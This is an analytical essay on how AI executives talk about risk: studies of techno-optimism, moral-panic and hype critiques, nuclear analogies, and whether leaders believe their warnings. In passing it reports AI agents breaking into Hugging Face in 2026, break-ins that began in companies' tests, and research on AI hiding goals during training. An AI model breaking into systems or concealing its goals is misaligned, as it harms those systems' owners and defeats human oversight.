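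Pérez-Urbina also identified a milder type, "benign techno-optimism", in which an author has grand hopes for technology but denies that progress is automatic and proposes non-technical remedies. The examples are a 2024 article by Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. Pérez-Urbina suspects that even this milder talk could shield companies by keeping them in charge of their own oversight.

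The texts became more polarised after the launch of ChatGPT. The four highest adherence scores and the two lowest all come from that period, but so do ten of the 14 texts. If the six extreme texts were scattered at random, all six would fall after the launch about 7% of the time, so the pattern is only suggestive. Some of the supporting figures are even weaker evidence. Four of the five texts that did most to dismiss worries came after the launch, but five texts picked at random would typically include three or four from that period.

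Five of the seven authors moved towards the doctrine between their two texts. Only Pichai and the investor Vinod Khosla have one text from before the launch and one from after it, and both moved towards the doctrine. Pérez-Urbina warns that an author's texts can differ because the occasions differ. Amodei, for example, gave his 2023 remarks at a summit on AI safety and wrote his 2024 essay to describe AI's benefits.

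In 13 of the 14 texts, the author acknowledged a risk and then justified it, managed it or resolved it in a way that favoured technology. In the other, the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen acknowledged no risks. Pérez-Urbina calls the pairing of a risk with a technical fix "particularly insidious", because repeating it makes further technology look like the natural answer to technology's harms.

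Still, most people who write about a problem also suggest a solution, and people who build technology tend to suggest technological ones. A structural engineer who warns about cracks in a bridge will recommend an engineering fix. Pérez-Urbina did not score independent scientists for comparison, so it isn't clear whether the habit is specific to AI executives or common among people who propose solutions.

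The sample is small, and Pérez-Urbina chose the codes and weights and selected the final texts from a pool of 32. The study left out interviews and short posts, so it doesn't include Musk or Hassabis. Three of the seven authors it covers are investors. Pérez-Urbina presents the metrics as a guide to closer reading and says that they don't measure anyone's beliefs. They also don't measure effects on readers, which would take surveys or experiments.

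### A panic led by the industry?

Pérez-Urbina's scheme gives a leader a point against the doctrine for writing that AI could kill everyone. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, treat the same statement as marketing. They argue that fear of AI has become a moral panic led by the industry.

The sociologist Stanley Cohen described the classic moral panic in 1972. Newspapers exaggerate a minor incident. Politicians and other public figures condemn some group as a threat to society's values, experts offer diagnoses, and the authorities respond with new laws or heavier policing, which often outlast the panic. The people blamed, Cohen's "folk devils", usually come from a marginal group, and blaming them distracts the public from the deeper causes of its anxiety.

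Luccioni and LaCroix think the panic over AI departs from this model in two ways. The people raising the alarm are the chief executives, chief scientists and investors of the companies that build AI, and the folk devil is an imagined, all-powerful version of those companies' software. In their view, the alarm helps the companies because saying that a product could destroy civilisation implies that it is powerful. It also draws attention away from the electricity, water, labour and copyrighted work that the industry uses. They add that protesters who attack "AI" as a single menace unwittingly help to spread the story, which is close to what the scholar Lee Vinsel calls criti-hype.

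Luccioni and LaCroix make their best point about language when discussing the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. They argue that talk of "rogue" agents made a failure of OpenAI's security sound like a quirk of its software, whereas under ordinary negligence and product safety law, the question would be what the company did. This criticism is fair, and readers can apply it to any account of the incident by checking who or what is the subject of each verb. It also applies to their own account, because they write in a footnote that OpenAI's agents "accessed the Internet in order to examine datasets", which makes the agents the actors and leaves out the break-in.

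Luccioni and LaCroix's wider argument is weaker. They support it with headlines and examples, but not with data on who warned first or most often. A moral panic is by definition out of proportion to the harm, so using the term requires knowing how large the danger is, and studying the language cannot establish that. Independent scientists with no product to promote also give the same warnings, which the argument does not easily explain. And because Luccioni and LaCroix read both promises and warnings as ways of legitimising the industry, it is hard to think of anything an AI leader could say about powerful AI that would count against their argument.

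### Deep hype

In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) tries to explain why excitement about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, has lasted so much longer than ordinary hype. In ordinary hype, a company promises a product soon, and people lose interest if it disappoints them. "Deep hype" is long-term overpromising about a transformation of civilisation. Its promises are so uncertain, and reach so far into an undefined future, that almost nobody can check them now.

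Belsunces Gonçalves lists nine areas of uncertainty. Four concern the technology itself: what AGI is, what it will be used for, when it will arrive and what it will be worth. The other five concern its consequences for government, the economy, relations between states, human survival and ethics. This vagueness is useful to promoters because people can keep investing in a technology that might do anything, even after a change of plan, whereas a narrow technology either works or fails. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined AGI as technology that generates at least $100 billion in profits, which shows how loosely even its builders have used the term.

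Both threats and promises sustain deep hype. Belsunces Gonçalves describes talk of extinction as "wishful worries", or imagined threats that overshadow current problems. These worries also let technology leaders present themselves as humanity's ethical guardians.

Deep hype is a good description of the 2023 extinction statement, which gave readers nothing to check, but not of Amodei's September 2026 warning about a captured internet, which readers can check within a year. The claim that AGI is always just out of reach also fits badly with the forecasts that Belsunces Gonçalves quotes. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave even odds of AGI by 2028. In 2025 Hassabis said it would begin to happen in 2030. These forecasts were made more than a decade apart but point to roughly the same years, so the expected date has not kept moving later.

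Belsunces Gonçalves also mistakenly places the Future of Life Institute's pause letter six days after Altman's Senate testimony. The letter came out in March 2023 and Altman testified in May. The order matters because the paper's argument is about who set off the alarm.

### Who else says the future is fixed?

People other than company leaders also present AI's future as settled. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compared one manifesto from each of three camps. They asked what future each author imagines, who wins and loses in it, how AI fits into the history of technology, and how much people can still change. They concluded that each camp treats the future as fixed unless people adopt its remedy, though the camps disagree about almost everything else.

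| Camp | Text | What will happen | Unless |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Existential risk | *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded | Superintelligent AI disempowers or kills humanity | Governments build an international "off switch" |
| Accelerationist | Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* | Markets and technology bring abundance | Regulators and pessimists get in the way |
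| Critical | The research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute, which focuses on present harms | AI deepens existing inequality | The communities it affects resist and share in decisions |

The comparison is useful because it includes critics of the industry. If they also talk of inevitability, such talk is weak evidence of a commercial motive. But the comparison covers only three texts, manifestos are blunter than most writing, and none of the three came from a frontier AI company.

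Oldenburg and Papyshev call all three "deterministic", which also seems too strong. A doctor who says that a patient will die without an operation is not a fatalist. The institutes that wrote two of these texts want people to change the outcome, and explain how. Asking what each author treats as unchangeable is more informative, because the answer differs from text to text.

### Reading *The Adolescence of Technology*

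Amodei's January 2026 essay came out too late for any of these 2025 studies to cover, but it is a good text for trying out their questions. He took the title from the film *Contact*, in which an astronomer wants to ask aliens how they survived their "technological adolescence" without destroying themselves. The metaphor suggests that this stage is unavoidable, since nobody chooses whether to go through adolescence.

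**Who acts?** Amodei tends to name who makes the safeguards but not who makes the powerful AI. Near the beginning, he writes that "humanity is about to be handed almost unimaginable power". The verb is passive, and he doesn't say who will do the handing, though Anthropic is one of the few companies that could. His "country of geniuses in a datacenter", an image that Quartz counted twelve times, also materialises somewhere in the world without a named maker. When he discusses safeguards, however, "we" at Anthropic write Claude's constitution, the document of values that the company trains its model to follow, and "we" study what happens inside the model.

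There are exceptions. Amodei writes that AI is already speeding up Anthropic's work on its next models. He also lists AI companies among those who might misuse AI to seize power, and admits this is "somewhat awkward" for the head of one.

Amodei thinks powerful AI probably became inevitable when the transistor was invented, if not earlier. He calls stopping or even substantially slowing it "fundamentally untenable". He treats only the outcome as open, and thinks the odds are good. This suits a company that builds AI and is known for caution, because if AI is coming anyway, critics can fault Anthropic only for how it builds it.

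But he also gives reasons that readers can examine. He argues that AI is enormously valuable, that there is no way to enforce a halt, and that if companies in democracies agreed to slow down, authoritarian states would keep going. Less than eight months later, he changed his mind and called for such an agreement. His January position was partly a judgement about politics, though it had looked like a fact about technology.

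Amodei especially trusts the judgement of people who build AI. He thinks people who don't build it every day are "wildly miscalibrated" about how often neat theories turn out to be wrong. He trusts democracies with AI more than autocracies, though within limits, and he wants the public to watch AI companies closely.

Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, notes that Amodei often offers Claude's constitution as a protection against dangers ranging from bioterrorism to loss of control. The constitution also helps distinguish Claude from competing products. Kahn calls Amodei's essay a "novella-length marketing message" as well as a call to action, but adds that this doesn't make Amodei insincere.

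He wants people to "wake up" and support a fairly modest programme: laws that make AI companies disclose their safety practices, a ban on selling advanced chips to China, and progressive taxes to share the gains. He also asks the wealthy to give money away, as he and his co-founders have pledged to do with 80% of their wealth. He wants stronger evidence of specific dangers before he asks for strict rules.

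These remedies only partly fit the pattern of answering risk with more technology. To prevent loss of control, Amodei begins with better training methods and research into how models work, but he also writes that because some companies will not behave well, "the only solution is legislation". His remedies for job losses are nearly all social or political. Under Pérez-Urbina's scheme, such proposals count double against the doctrine, so the essay would probably fall near the benign techno-optimists.

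Critics disagreed about whether the essay was too alarming or not alarming enough. Quartz called it a "positioning statement" in which Amodei describes a gold rush he is helping to lead and pitches Anthropic as the only company worrying publicly. According to Quartz, he wants the world to believe that Anthropic can "both sell the engine and mind the speed limit".

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who puts the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at around 40%, agreed with Amodei's core message but thought he understated the danger. He objected that Amodei seemed to dismiss high estimates of takeover risk as quasi-religious "doomerism" and argued against simplified versions of the arguments for them. The objection is partly fair. Amodei acknowledges that many people have thought soberly about the risks for years, but the pessimists he answers at length think disaster is inevitable,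 and a 40% estimate doesn't imply that.

Greenblatt also felt that Amodei was implying that Anthropic had the problem under control, though Greenblatt himself thought the risk of AI takeover might be about 20% even if Anthropic led its rivals by three months. Another reader replied that he had not read the essay that way.

Both complaints are about the trust that Amodei invites readers to place in Anthropic, though they look opposite. He describes a danger that is large enough to frighten people and small enough for a careful company to manage. That description benefits a company that presents itself as the careful one, but he would also give it if he sincerely believed that AI was very dangerous and that careful people could make it safe.

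## Why do AI leaders compare AI to nuclear weapons, and does the comparison hold?

Amodei's January essay also contains a nuclear analogy. He repeated it in public, and Nvidia's chief executive later called it lunacy. Since at least 2014, AI leaders have compared AI with nuclear weapons, nuclear power or the bodies that govern them, for different purposes. Some want to convey how much harm AI could do. Others want to describe the burden on its builders, spur on their own side in a race, restrict exports or propose international inspectors. For each purpose, the speaker takes a different role and suggests a different owner for the technology.

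### The size of the harm

In August 2014 Musk recommended *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about machines that far outthink people, and wrote on Twitter that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". He did not say whether he meant that AI could kill more people than nuclear weapons or that it was more likely to kill people. The 2023 extinction statement was more cautious and did not rank AI against nuclear war.

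People who think AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons can still disagree about who, if anyone, should own it. They could want a ban, a state monopoly or a head start for the most careful company. The claim also raises the standing of anyone who builds AI, since few people have ever controlled something more dangerous than a nuclear arsenal. Musk gained little from this when he made the claim in 2014, but he had his own AI company by the time he repeated it in September 2026.

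### The scientist's responsibility

Altman has compared OpenAI with the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. Cade Metz reported in The New York Times in 2023 that Altman had paraphrased Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who ran the project's laboratory at Los Alamos: "Technology happens because it is possible." Altman also pointed out that he and Oppenheimer share a birthday. In a 2025 podcast he cited the project again as an example of scientists looking at their creation and asking, "What have we done?" Amodei has recommended *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, Richard Rhodes's history of the project.

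Comparing AI to nuclear weapons presents the speaker as a historic figure with a heavy conscience. It also partly excuses him, because if technology gets built simply because it is possible, someone else would have built AI anyway.

Oppenheimer helped build the atomic bomb for a government that owned it and decided when to use it. In *AI's Oppenheimer Moment*, an essay for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, Torenberg (2026) describes a scene from the 2023 film about Oppenheimer in which he tells President Truman that he feels he has blood on his hands. Truman replies that people in Hiroshima care who dropped the bomb, not who built it. Altman's company, by contrast, builds its models, keeps them, and decides who may use them and for what. Altman therefore has much of Truman's role as well as Oppenheimer's, and unlike Oppenheimer, he has investors to repay.

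### The arms race

In July 2024 Altman set out what governments and companies should do so that "democratic AI" would prevail over "authoritarian AI", as Ma reported in *Sam Altman issues call to arms* (2024). By January 2026 such talk was common at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Bloomberg's *Tech Chiefs at Davos Highlight AI’s Power as a Geopolitical Tool* (2026) summed up the executives' message by calling AI "one more piece of firepower" in the struggle between the United States and China.

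If AI development is an arms race, a leading AI company is a national asset, and its own country and allies should hold the technology. This conflicts with Musk's use of the analogy, because people who hear that a dictatorship is about to get AI first will want to speed up, whereas hearing that AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons may make them want to slow down.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) found broad agreement among scholars that competition over AI as a whole is not an arms race, because AI has uses throughout the economy, although militaries may well race to build AI weapons. The paper also describes a model by Stafford and colleagues that combines the fears of a nuclear arms race with the rewards of a patent race. In that model, spending on safety can increase the danger because it encourages competitors to deploy immature systems sooner. The danger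 is also greater when the competitors are closely matched.

### Chips as weapons material

In January 2026 the Trump administration was moving to let Nvidia sell its H200, an advanced data-centre chip, to China. Amodei called this "crazy" in an interview at Davos. "It's a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea," he said, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). He argued that the United States was years ahead in chips and that cutting off the supply would give it "the time and the buffer to deal with these dangers properly", as quoted by the markets site Finviz. His criticism was awkward because Nvidia and Microsoft had announced plans two months earlier to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, as eWeek's *Davos 2026* noted.

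In April, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel put the comparison to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who called it "lunacy". Patel then offered a milder version, that computing power is like enriched uranium because both have good and bad uses. Huang called that "a lousy analogy" and said, "It's a chip, and it's a chip that they [the Chinese] can make themselves." He argued that China has so much cheap energy that it can link together large numbers of older chips. He also said that half the world's AI developers are in China and that America would lose if they learned to build on Chinese hardware.

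Patel replied that any extra computing power helps. He said that by some estimates China could produce only a tenth as much as the United States, so American companies would reach dangerous abilities first and have time to prepare. His example was Mythos, an Anthropic model good at finding security flaws. Anthropic gave American companies early access so they could fix their software before a wider release. Patel also saw a tension in Huang's position. If Nvidia's chips are much better than Chinese ones, selling them must help China's AI developers, and if they make no difference, it is hard to see why China would buy them. Huang answered that customers without a better choice take the only one they have. He later conceded Patel's main point, saying "of course we're going to send them compute," but questioned why it mattered.

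Huang is right that a chip is not a bomb, and that China can make chips, whereas a country without a weapons programme cannot easily make warheads. But these are mostly objections to Amodei's wording. Amodei wanted a delay, and a country that can eventually make its own chips can still be set back by years.

According to Tom's Hardware, Huang objected a month later to comparing his chips with atomic bombs, saying that a billion people have them and that he recommends them to his family. This is a weaker answer, because people mainly buy Nvidia graphics cards for video games, while companies install chips like the H200 by the thousand in data centres.

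Patel's uranium comparison is also flawed because countries do sell each other enriched uranium, which neither man mentioned. Many power stations run on imported fuel that is enriched too little for a bomb, and the buyers accept inspections. Anyone who takes the comparison seriously should therefore consider both a ban and selling some chips to customers who accept inspections.

Amodei thinks democracies should have the chips, a policy that would also slow Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Huang complained that such policies hurt the whole American chip industry "for the benefit of one company". He wants chips to be available everywhere, which would also benefit Nvidia because it sells them.

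### An atomic agency for AI

In May 2023 Altman and two other founders of OpenAI, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, proposed "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, their term for AI dramatically more capable than a system that matches people. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes civilian nuclear technology and checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) describes the AI version:

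- It would cover any project above a certain threshold of capability or computing power.
- It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how they deployed and secured their models.
- It could track computing power and energy use to find out who was building what.
- Companies would adopt parts of the regime voluntarily at first, and individual countries could then make them compulsory.

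Models below the threshold would not need a licence or audit. The founders also wanted each country to decide what an AI may say. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, soon supported the idea, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

OpenAI's proposal went further than the IAEA does in one respect. The IAEA mainly inspects countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons, and it does not limit the arsenals of those that have them. An exact copy for AI would police everyone except the leading AI powers. OpenAI proposed inspecting the leaders, including itself, which counts in its favour. It also treated itself as something like a nuclear power, and exempted the products it was selling at the time.

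Altman raised the idea again in February 2026, telling a summit in New Delhi that the world "may need something like the IAEA" that could respond quickly as circumstances change (Digital Watch, *Keynote-Sam Altman*, 2026). In May, hours before Trump met Xi Jinping, Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) reported that OpenAI's Chris Lehane backed a global body that the United States would lead and China would join. In June, Altman and Pachocki wrote in *Built for broad benefit* (2026) that an international organisation should make it possible to slow frontier development when needed.

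Altman's July version, in the Financial Times, was gentler. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) describes a forum that would set standards, analyse risks and share the technology with countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules". He hoped it would also restrain unsafe racing between the labs. The offer resembles the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, under which countries that agree not to acquire nuclear weapons get help with peaceful nuclear technology. Altman's forum would put the United States, and the American companies whose technology it shares, at the centre.

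The IAEA has had trouble with members that stop cooperating. North Korea expelled its inspectors and left the agency in 1994, as Quartz pointed out when OpenAI first made its proposal. Governments would also have to create an AI agency, and in September 2026 the American government refused. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that Altman and Amodei asked the Council for international safeguards. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied that worries about control were no reason to constrain AI with a "new global governance structure".

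The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reported that Altman told OpenAI's staff in October about three ways the industry might develop AI safely. The details here come from a Chinese-language summary by 龙, *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路”*. Altman preferred the first option, an agency like the IAEA. The second, which he credited to Hassabis, would merge the leading labs or pool their work in a body like CERN, the European physics laboratory. In the third, which Altman called obviously bad, one company would automate AI research first and use its wealth to deprive all the others of computing power. He also said that OpenAI could not give ground to its competitors for now, although he had told the Security Council three weeks earlier that OpenAI had slowed down "unilaterally" in the past and would again. The two remarks are compatible if by slowing down he meant delaying a single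 model, which would be a small promise.

### What scholars have learned from the comparison

Hatz, a researcher at Uppsala University, searched academic databases, preprints and the web for English-language work that used nuclear history or strategy to draw lessons for AI. Hatz excluded studies that mentioned the analogy without engaging with a nuclear case or theory, and those that made no recommendations, then sorted the remaining 43 works into four problem areas.

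| Problem area | Nuclear precedent | Example of a lesson for AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early development | The years from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the first plans for control | Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, so developers should not count on secrecy to give them time for safety work at the end |
| International security | Deterrence and Cold War rivalry | Countries might deter each other from seeking dominance by threatening to sabotage AI infrastructure |
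| International agreements | The IAEA and arms control treaties | Inspectors may find it easier to keep track of chips than of software |
| Domestic safety | Regulation of nuclear power stations, and liability law | Developers should have to show that risks are below a set limit |

Hatz's central finding is that nuclear history can teach scholars about AI even if the two technologies aren't closely alike. Critics often dismiss the analogy because of those differences, but concepts from nuclear history, such as deterrence, help people say exactly how AI differs. The history also offers cautionary lessons when a policy that worked for nuclear weapons would fail for AI. And it widens the range of policies that people will discuss, because serious statesmen once considered handing the world's most dangerous technology to an international body.

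This is a reasonable defence of studying nuclear history, but it is hard to see what would count against it. The analogy is considered useful if a policy transfers, and also if it doesn't, because the failure serves as a warning. Hatz also selected works by people who had already decided that the comparison was worth pursuing. The defence applies much less to an executive on a stage, who usually wants listeners to believe that the two things are alike, as Amodei did when he brought up North Korea, rather than to explore their differences.

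### Where the comparison fits

Unlike a nuclear weapon, which has one purpose, AI can be used for many, including writing software, teaching children and breaking into computers. Altman and Pachocki open their June plan by comparing AI to the arrival of electricity in rural America. Both comparisons can be apt, since splitting the atom led to both bombs and electricity. But keeping AI in a few hands would harm the public far more than restricting warheads in the same way, because people would lose AI's benefits.

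Copying is a bigger problem for the comparison. The basic physics of the bomb has been public for decades, yet only nine countries have one, largely because enriched uranium and plutonium are so hard to make. With AI, the expensive part is training, and the result is a file. Anyone who steals or downloads a trained model can use it without paying for the training, and can copy it without limit. Chips are scarcer and easier to control, which is why several of the scholars in Hatz's review compare them with nuclear material. Sastry and colleagues, who are among those scholars, concede that chips are harder to detect because they emit no radiation, and that the release of a trained model has no close nuclear parallel.

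The Manhattan Project was a government program, whereas private companies build most advanced AI, which weakens Altman's comparison between the two. But governments still have some power over these companies. In June 2026, a US Commerce Department order briefly forced Anthropic to withdraw two of its models, SiliconANGLE reported, and OpenAI agreed to offer its next models first to government-approved partners.

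After Hiroshima, nobody could doubt what an atomic bomb would do. AI has caused no comparable disaster, and the break-ins of 2026 killed no one. Informed people still disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe, which makes it harder to persuade countries to accept inspectors. A fairer comparison may be with 1939, when physicists such as Leo Szilard feared a bomb that nobody had built. Szilard was right, but other experts' fears have proved wrong, so his example doesn't show that people who fear AI are right.

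Inspectors can visit an enrichment plant, and in 1949 American aircraft detected the first Soviet test from radioactive particles in the air. AI training is harder to detect because a data centre looks much the same from outside whether it is training a dangerous model or serving a shopping website. Mauricio Baker is more hopeful in a study Hatz cites. He thinks verification could become about as manageable as it was for nuclear arms control if inspectors focus on chips and governments prepare the methods early.

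AI looks worse than nuclear weapons when it comes to deterrence. Nuclear deterrence works on the people who might use a bomb, because the bomb does not choose its own target. Threatening a government with retaliation does little good if its AI systems are acting against its wishes. Bengio told the Security Council that AI working independently of human control would be a danger that "none can contain alone", according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026).

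Nuclear power is a closer match than nuclear weapons, since companies run the power stations, the public benefits and a regulator can demand evidence of safety before anything starts. *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* (Chen, 2026) reports that a former safety lead at OpenAI made this comparison in October 2026 and asked for "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" before frontier models are released. *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Altman took a similar position, saying companies should not train a model unless they can make a strong case that it will stay under human control. He added that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable, whether 10% or 0.1%. Nuclear regulators are less strict, since they set a limit and make the operator prove that the risk is below it.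 Nobody knows how to calculate such a figure for an AI model, so regulating AI like nuclear power is still a goal.

### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up. Bernard Baruch, a financier appointed by President Truman, presented the plan to the United Nations. An international authority would control the raw materials and run all dangerous nuclear work. It would inspect every country and punish violators, and no country could veto the punishment. Once these controls were working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

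The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, with the bombs destroyed first and the controls set up afterwards. The order mattered because the side that acted first would be exposed if the deal collapsed halfway. Baruch's plan required the Soviets to open their territory to inspectors and stop their own research while the Americans still had bombs. The Americans, if they had accepted the Soviet order, would have destroyed their bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviets were building some. Baruch's plan never took effect, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

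Hatz reports two explanations for the plan's failure. Zaidi and Dafoe blame growing Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, too much secrecy and American domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues emphasise that the Soviets saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and conclude that rivals will not accept a proposal that locks in one country's lead.

Amodei's coordinated pacing would preserve the American lead, and Altman's forum would be "US-led", so a Chinese official could reasonably see either as a new Baruch Plan. Amodei might answer that the lead gives China a reason to negotiate. But in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, its lead did not persuade Stalin to accept a deal, though he might have refused any plan because his own bomb project was under way.

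Boudreaux and colleagues contrast the plan with the non-proliferation treaty, which became possible only when both superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. Hassabis said at Davos that Chinese AI was only months behind, so the United States and China are much closer to equality than the United States and the Soviet Union were in 1946. That may make a deal easier to reach, but if Stafford and colleagues are right about closely matched competitors, it also makes the wait for one more dangerous.

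Governments' positions have also changed. In 1946 the American government proposed international control and the Soviet Union refused. At the Security Council in 2026, China called for shared governance and the heads of American companies asked for common standards, but the American government said no. Altman had already tried flattery, saying that Trump and Xi would both win the Nobel Peace Prize for a deal on AI, and that even an agreement on "some shared standards and testing" would be a wonderful accomplishment (Ma, 2026, *Trump and Xi Jinping would both win the Nobel Peace Prize*).

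### Why sell the weapon to the public?

AI companies sell the public access to their technology, which the makers of atomic bombs never did. In their June plan, Altman and Pachocki ask for an international body that could slow frontier development to reduce catastrophic risk, and a few paragraphs later they promise to "give everyone on Earth a personal AGI". That promise would be absurd if AI were like a nuclear weapon, so a sceptic can reasonably conclude that they don't believe the comparison.

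OpenAI's 2023 proposal offers a partial reply. Altman and his co-founders wrote that the systems of the day carried risks similar to those of other internet technologies, and that the agency they proposed was meant for much more powerful future systems. They were working towards such systems because they expected enormous benefits and because stopping everyone would take "something like a global surveillance regime", which might fail anyway. In New Delhi, Altman added that concentrating AI in one company or country "could lead to ruin", and that sharing control means accepting that some things will go wrong so that one thing does not go "mega wrong". This is the opposite of nuclear policy, which tries to keep the number of countries with weapons small.

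The best reply is that selling access to AI is like selling nuclear electricity. A household that buys the electricity does not receive any uranium, and someone who pays for ChatGPT or Claude can use the model but does not possess it. The company can refuse requests, watch for misuse and cut the customer off. On this view, the most dangerous place is inside the company, where it trains and tests new models. The 2026 break-ins fit that view, since they began in the companies' own tests. A leader can therefore consistently want inspectors inside AI companies and still sell access to the models.

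The reply does not cover open-weight models, whose users get the model itself as well as its output. It also depends on the company knowing when a model has become too dangerous to sell. OpenAI's founders based their 2023 proposal on a threshold for that purpose but gave no figure for it.

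## Do the people who give the warnings believe them?

A company can sell access to AI and call the technology dangerous without contradicting itself, but that doesn't show that its leaders believe their warnings. What they said in private, or before they had an AI product, is better evidence.

### Before there was a product

Shane Legg finished a doctoral thesis on superintelligent machines in 2008, two years before he co-founded DeepMind. He ended it with a warning that such a machine would come close to absolute power. In a 2011 interview, when DeepMind was a small start-up with no product, he called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", ahead of an engineered pathogen. He put the chance of human extinction within a year of something like human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. He signed the extinction statement in 2023.

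Musk's 2014 warnings and Altman's 2015 blog post also came before either man had an AI company. Amodei's 2016 paper on accidents shows early concern about safety, but it is weaker evidence that he feared extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, has a longer record on extinction risk. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, writes that Hubinger, his former manager, has worked on these problems for almost a decade, since long before language models made money. Hubinger was the lead author of a 2019 paper arguing that an AI system could develop goals of its own and hide them during training.

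These people still had something to promote. DeepMind needed investors and OpenAI would soon need researchers, and talk of world-changing machines attracted both. But the early statements rule out the idea that AI companies invented the fear to market chatbots. The statements can't show that the fear lasted, since people can keep repeating a warning after they stop believing it.

### The OpenAI founders' private messages

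In 2024 Musk sued Altman and OpenAI, claiming they had betrayed the non-profit mission he had helped fund. The lawsuit made years of private messages public, some as court exhibits and some because OpenAI published them in its defence.

On 25 May 2015 Altman emailed Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and had concluded "almost definitely not". Since it would probably happen anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested "a Manhattan Project for AI" and promised to support regulation. The email matches what Altman was saying in public, but it was also a pitch to a rich man who had already called AI more dangerous than nuclear weapons, so Altman had a reason to sound worried.

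An email from Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director at the time, is better evidence. In January 2016 he warned his co-founders that if OpenAI published everything, someone unscrupulous with enough hardware might build an unsafe AI that improved itself very quickly. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, though sharing its work was the right strategy for now, partly "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup". OpenAI had publicly presented itself as open only a few weeks earlier, and its founders were already planning to make it less open. But the exchange also suggests that they sincerely believed in the danger, because Sutskever gave it as his reason and was not trying to raise money.

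Other messages show the founders doubting one another. In September 2017, during a fight over who would control a for-profit version of OpenAI, Sutskever and Greg Brockman told Musk that the company existed to "avoid an AGI dictatorship" and that his terms would let him become the dictator. They asked Altman, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" Two people who worked with Altman every day couldn't tell, so outsiders should be cautious about inferring his motives from interviews.

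In his private journal from the same year, Brockman asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" In another entry he worried that a promise to stay a non-profit would be a lie if OpenAI became a company a few months later. OpenAI replied that Musk's lawyers had quoted the journal out of context. The entries are good evidence that Brockman wanted to be rich, but he could easily have wanted that and feared AI too.

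Sutskever confirmed under oath in October 2025 that he had written a memo to OpenAI's board in 2023 accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". The accusation concerned how Altman treated his executives, not what he said about AI, and Sutskever signed a letter asking for Altman's return within days of voting to remove him. The memo is still a reason to give Altman's descriptions of his own motives less weight than his early messages.

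None of the best-known messages shows a founder privately calling the danger invented or exaggerated. Musk's lawyers had a strong incentive to find such a message, because his complaint accused Altman of winning him over by "preying on" his concern about existential danger. Its absence is therefore some evidence that the founders believed their warnings, although people who deceive a business partner don't always admit it in writing.

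No lawsuit has exposed the private messages of Anthropic's or Google DeepMind's leaders to the same extent, so their records may look cleaner only because fewer people have looked. In July 2025, WIRED obtained one such message, in which Amodei told Anthropic's staff that the company would seek investment from Gulf states. He wrote that this would probably enrich "dictators" and that he was "not thrilled about it". He had publicly warned about authoritarian governments gaining power through AI, and the message suggests that he meant those warnings but let the need for capital outweigh them.

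### What insiders said in September 2026

Jacob Coxon worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. When he resigned, he wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* quotes his further claim that many executives and senior researchers choose their words "to sound sensible" in the press, while "the same people express fear privately".

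If leaders exaggerated the danger to sell AI, they should sound calmer in private than in public. Coxon said they sound more worried in private. But his claim is second-hand, he named nobody, and he had been at Anthropic for only four months. Leaders also have a motive to sound worried in front of staff who share the fear.

Coxon's finances make him more credible. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Coxon told Axios he had left Anthropic two months before any of his shares in it vested, and so had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", though he still owned shares in OpenAI. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, which someone trying to damage the company would be unlikely to volunteer.

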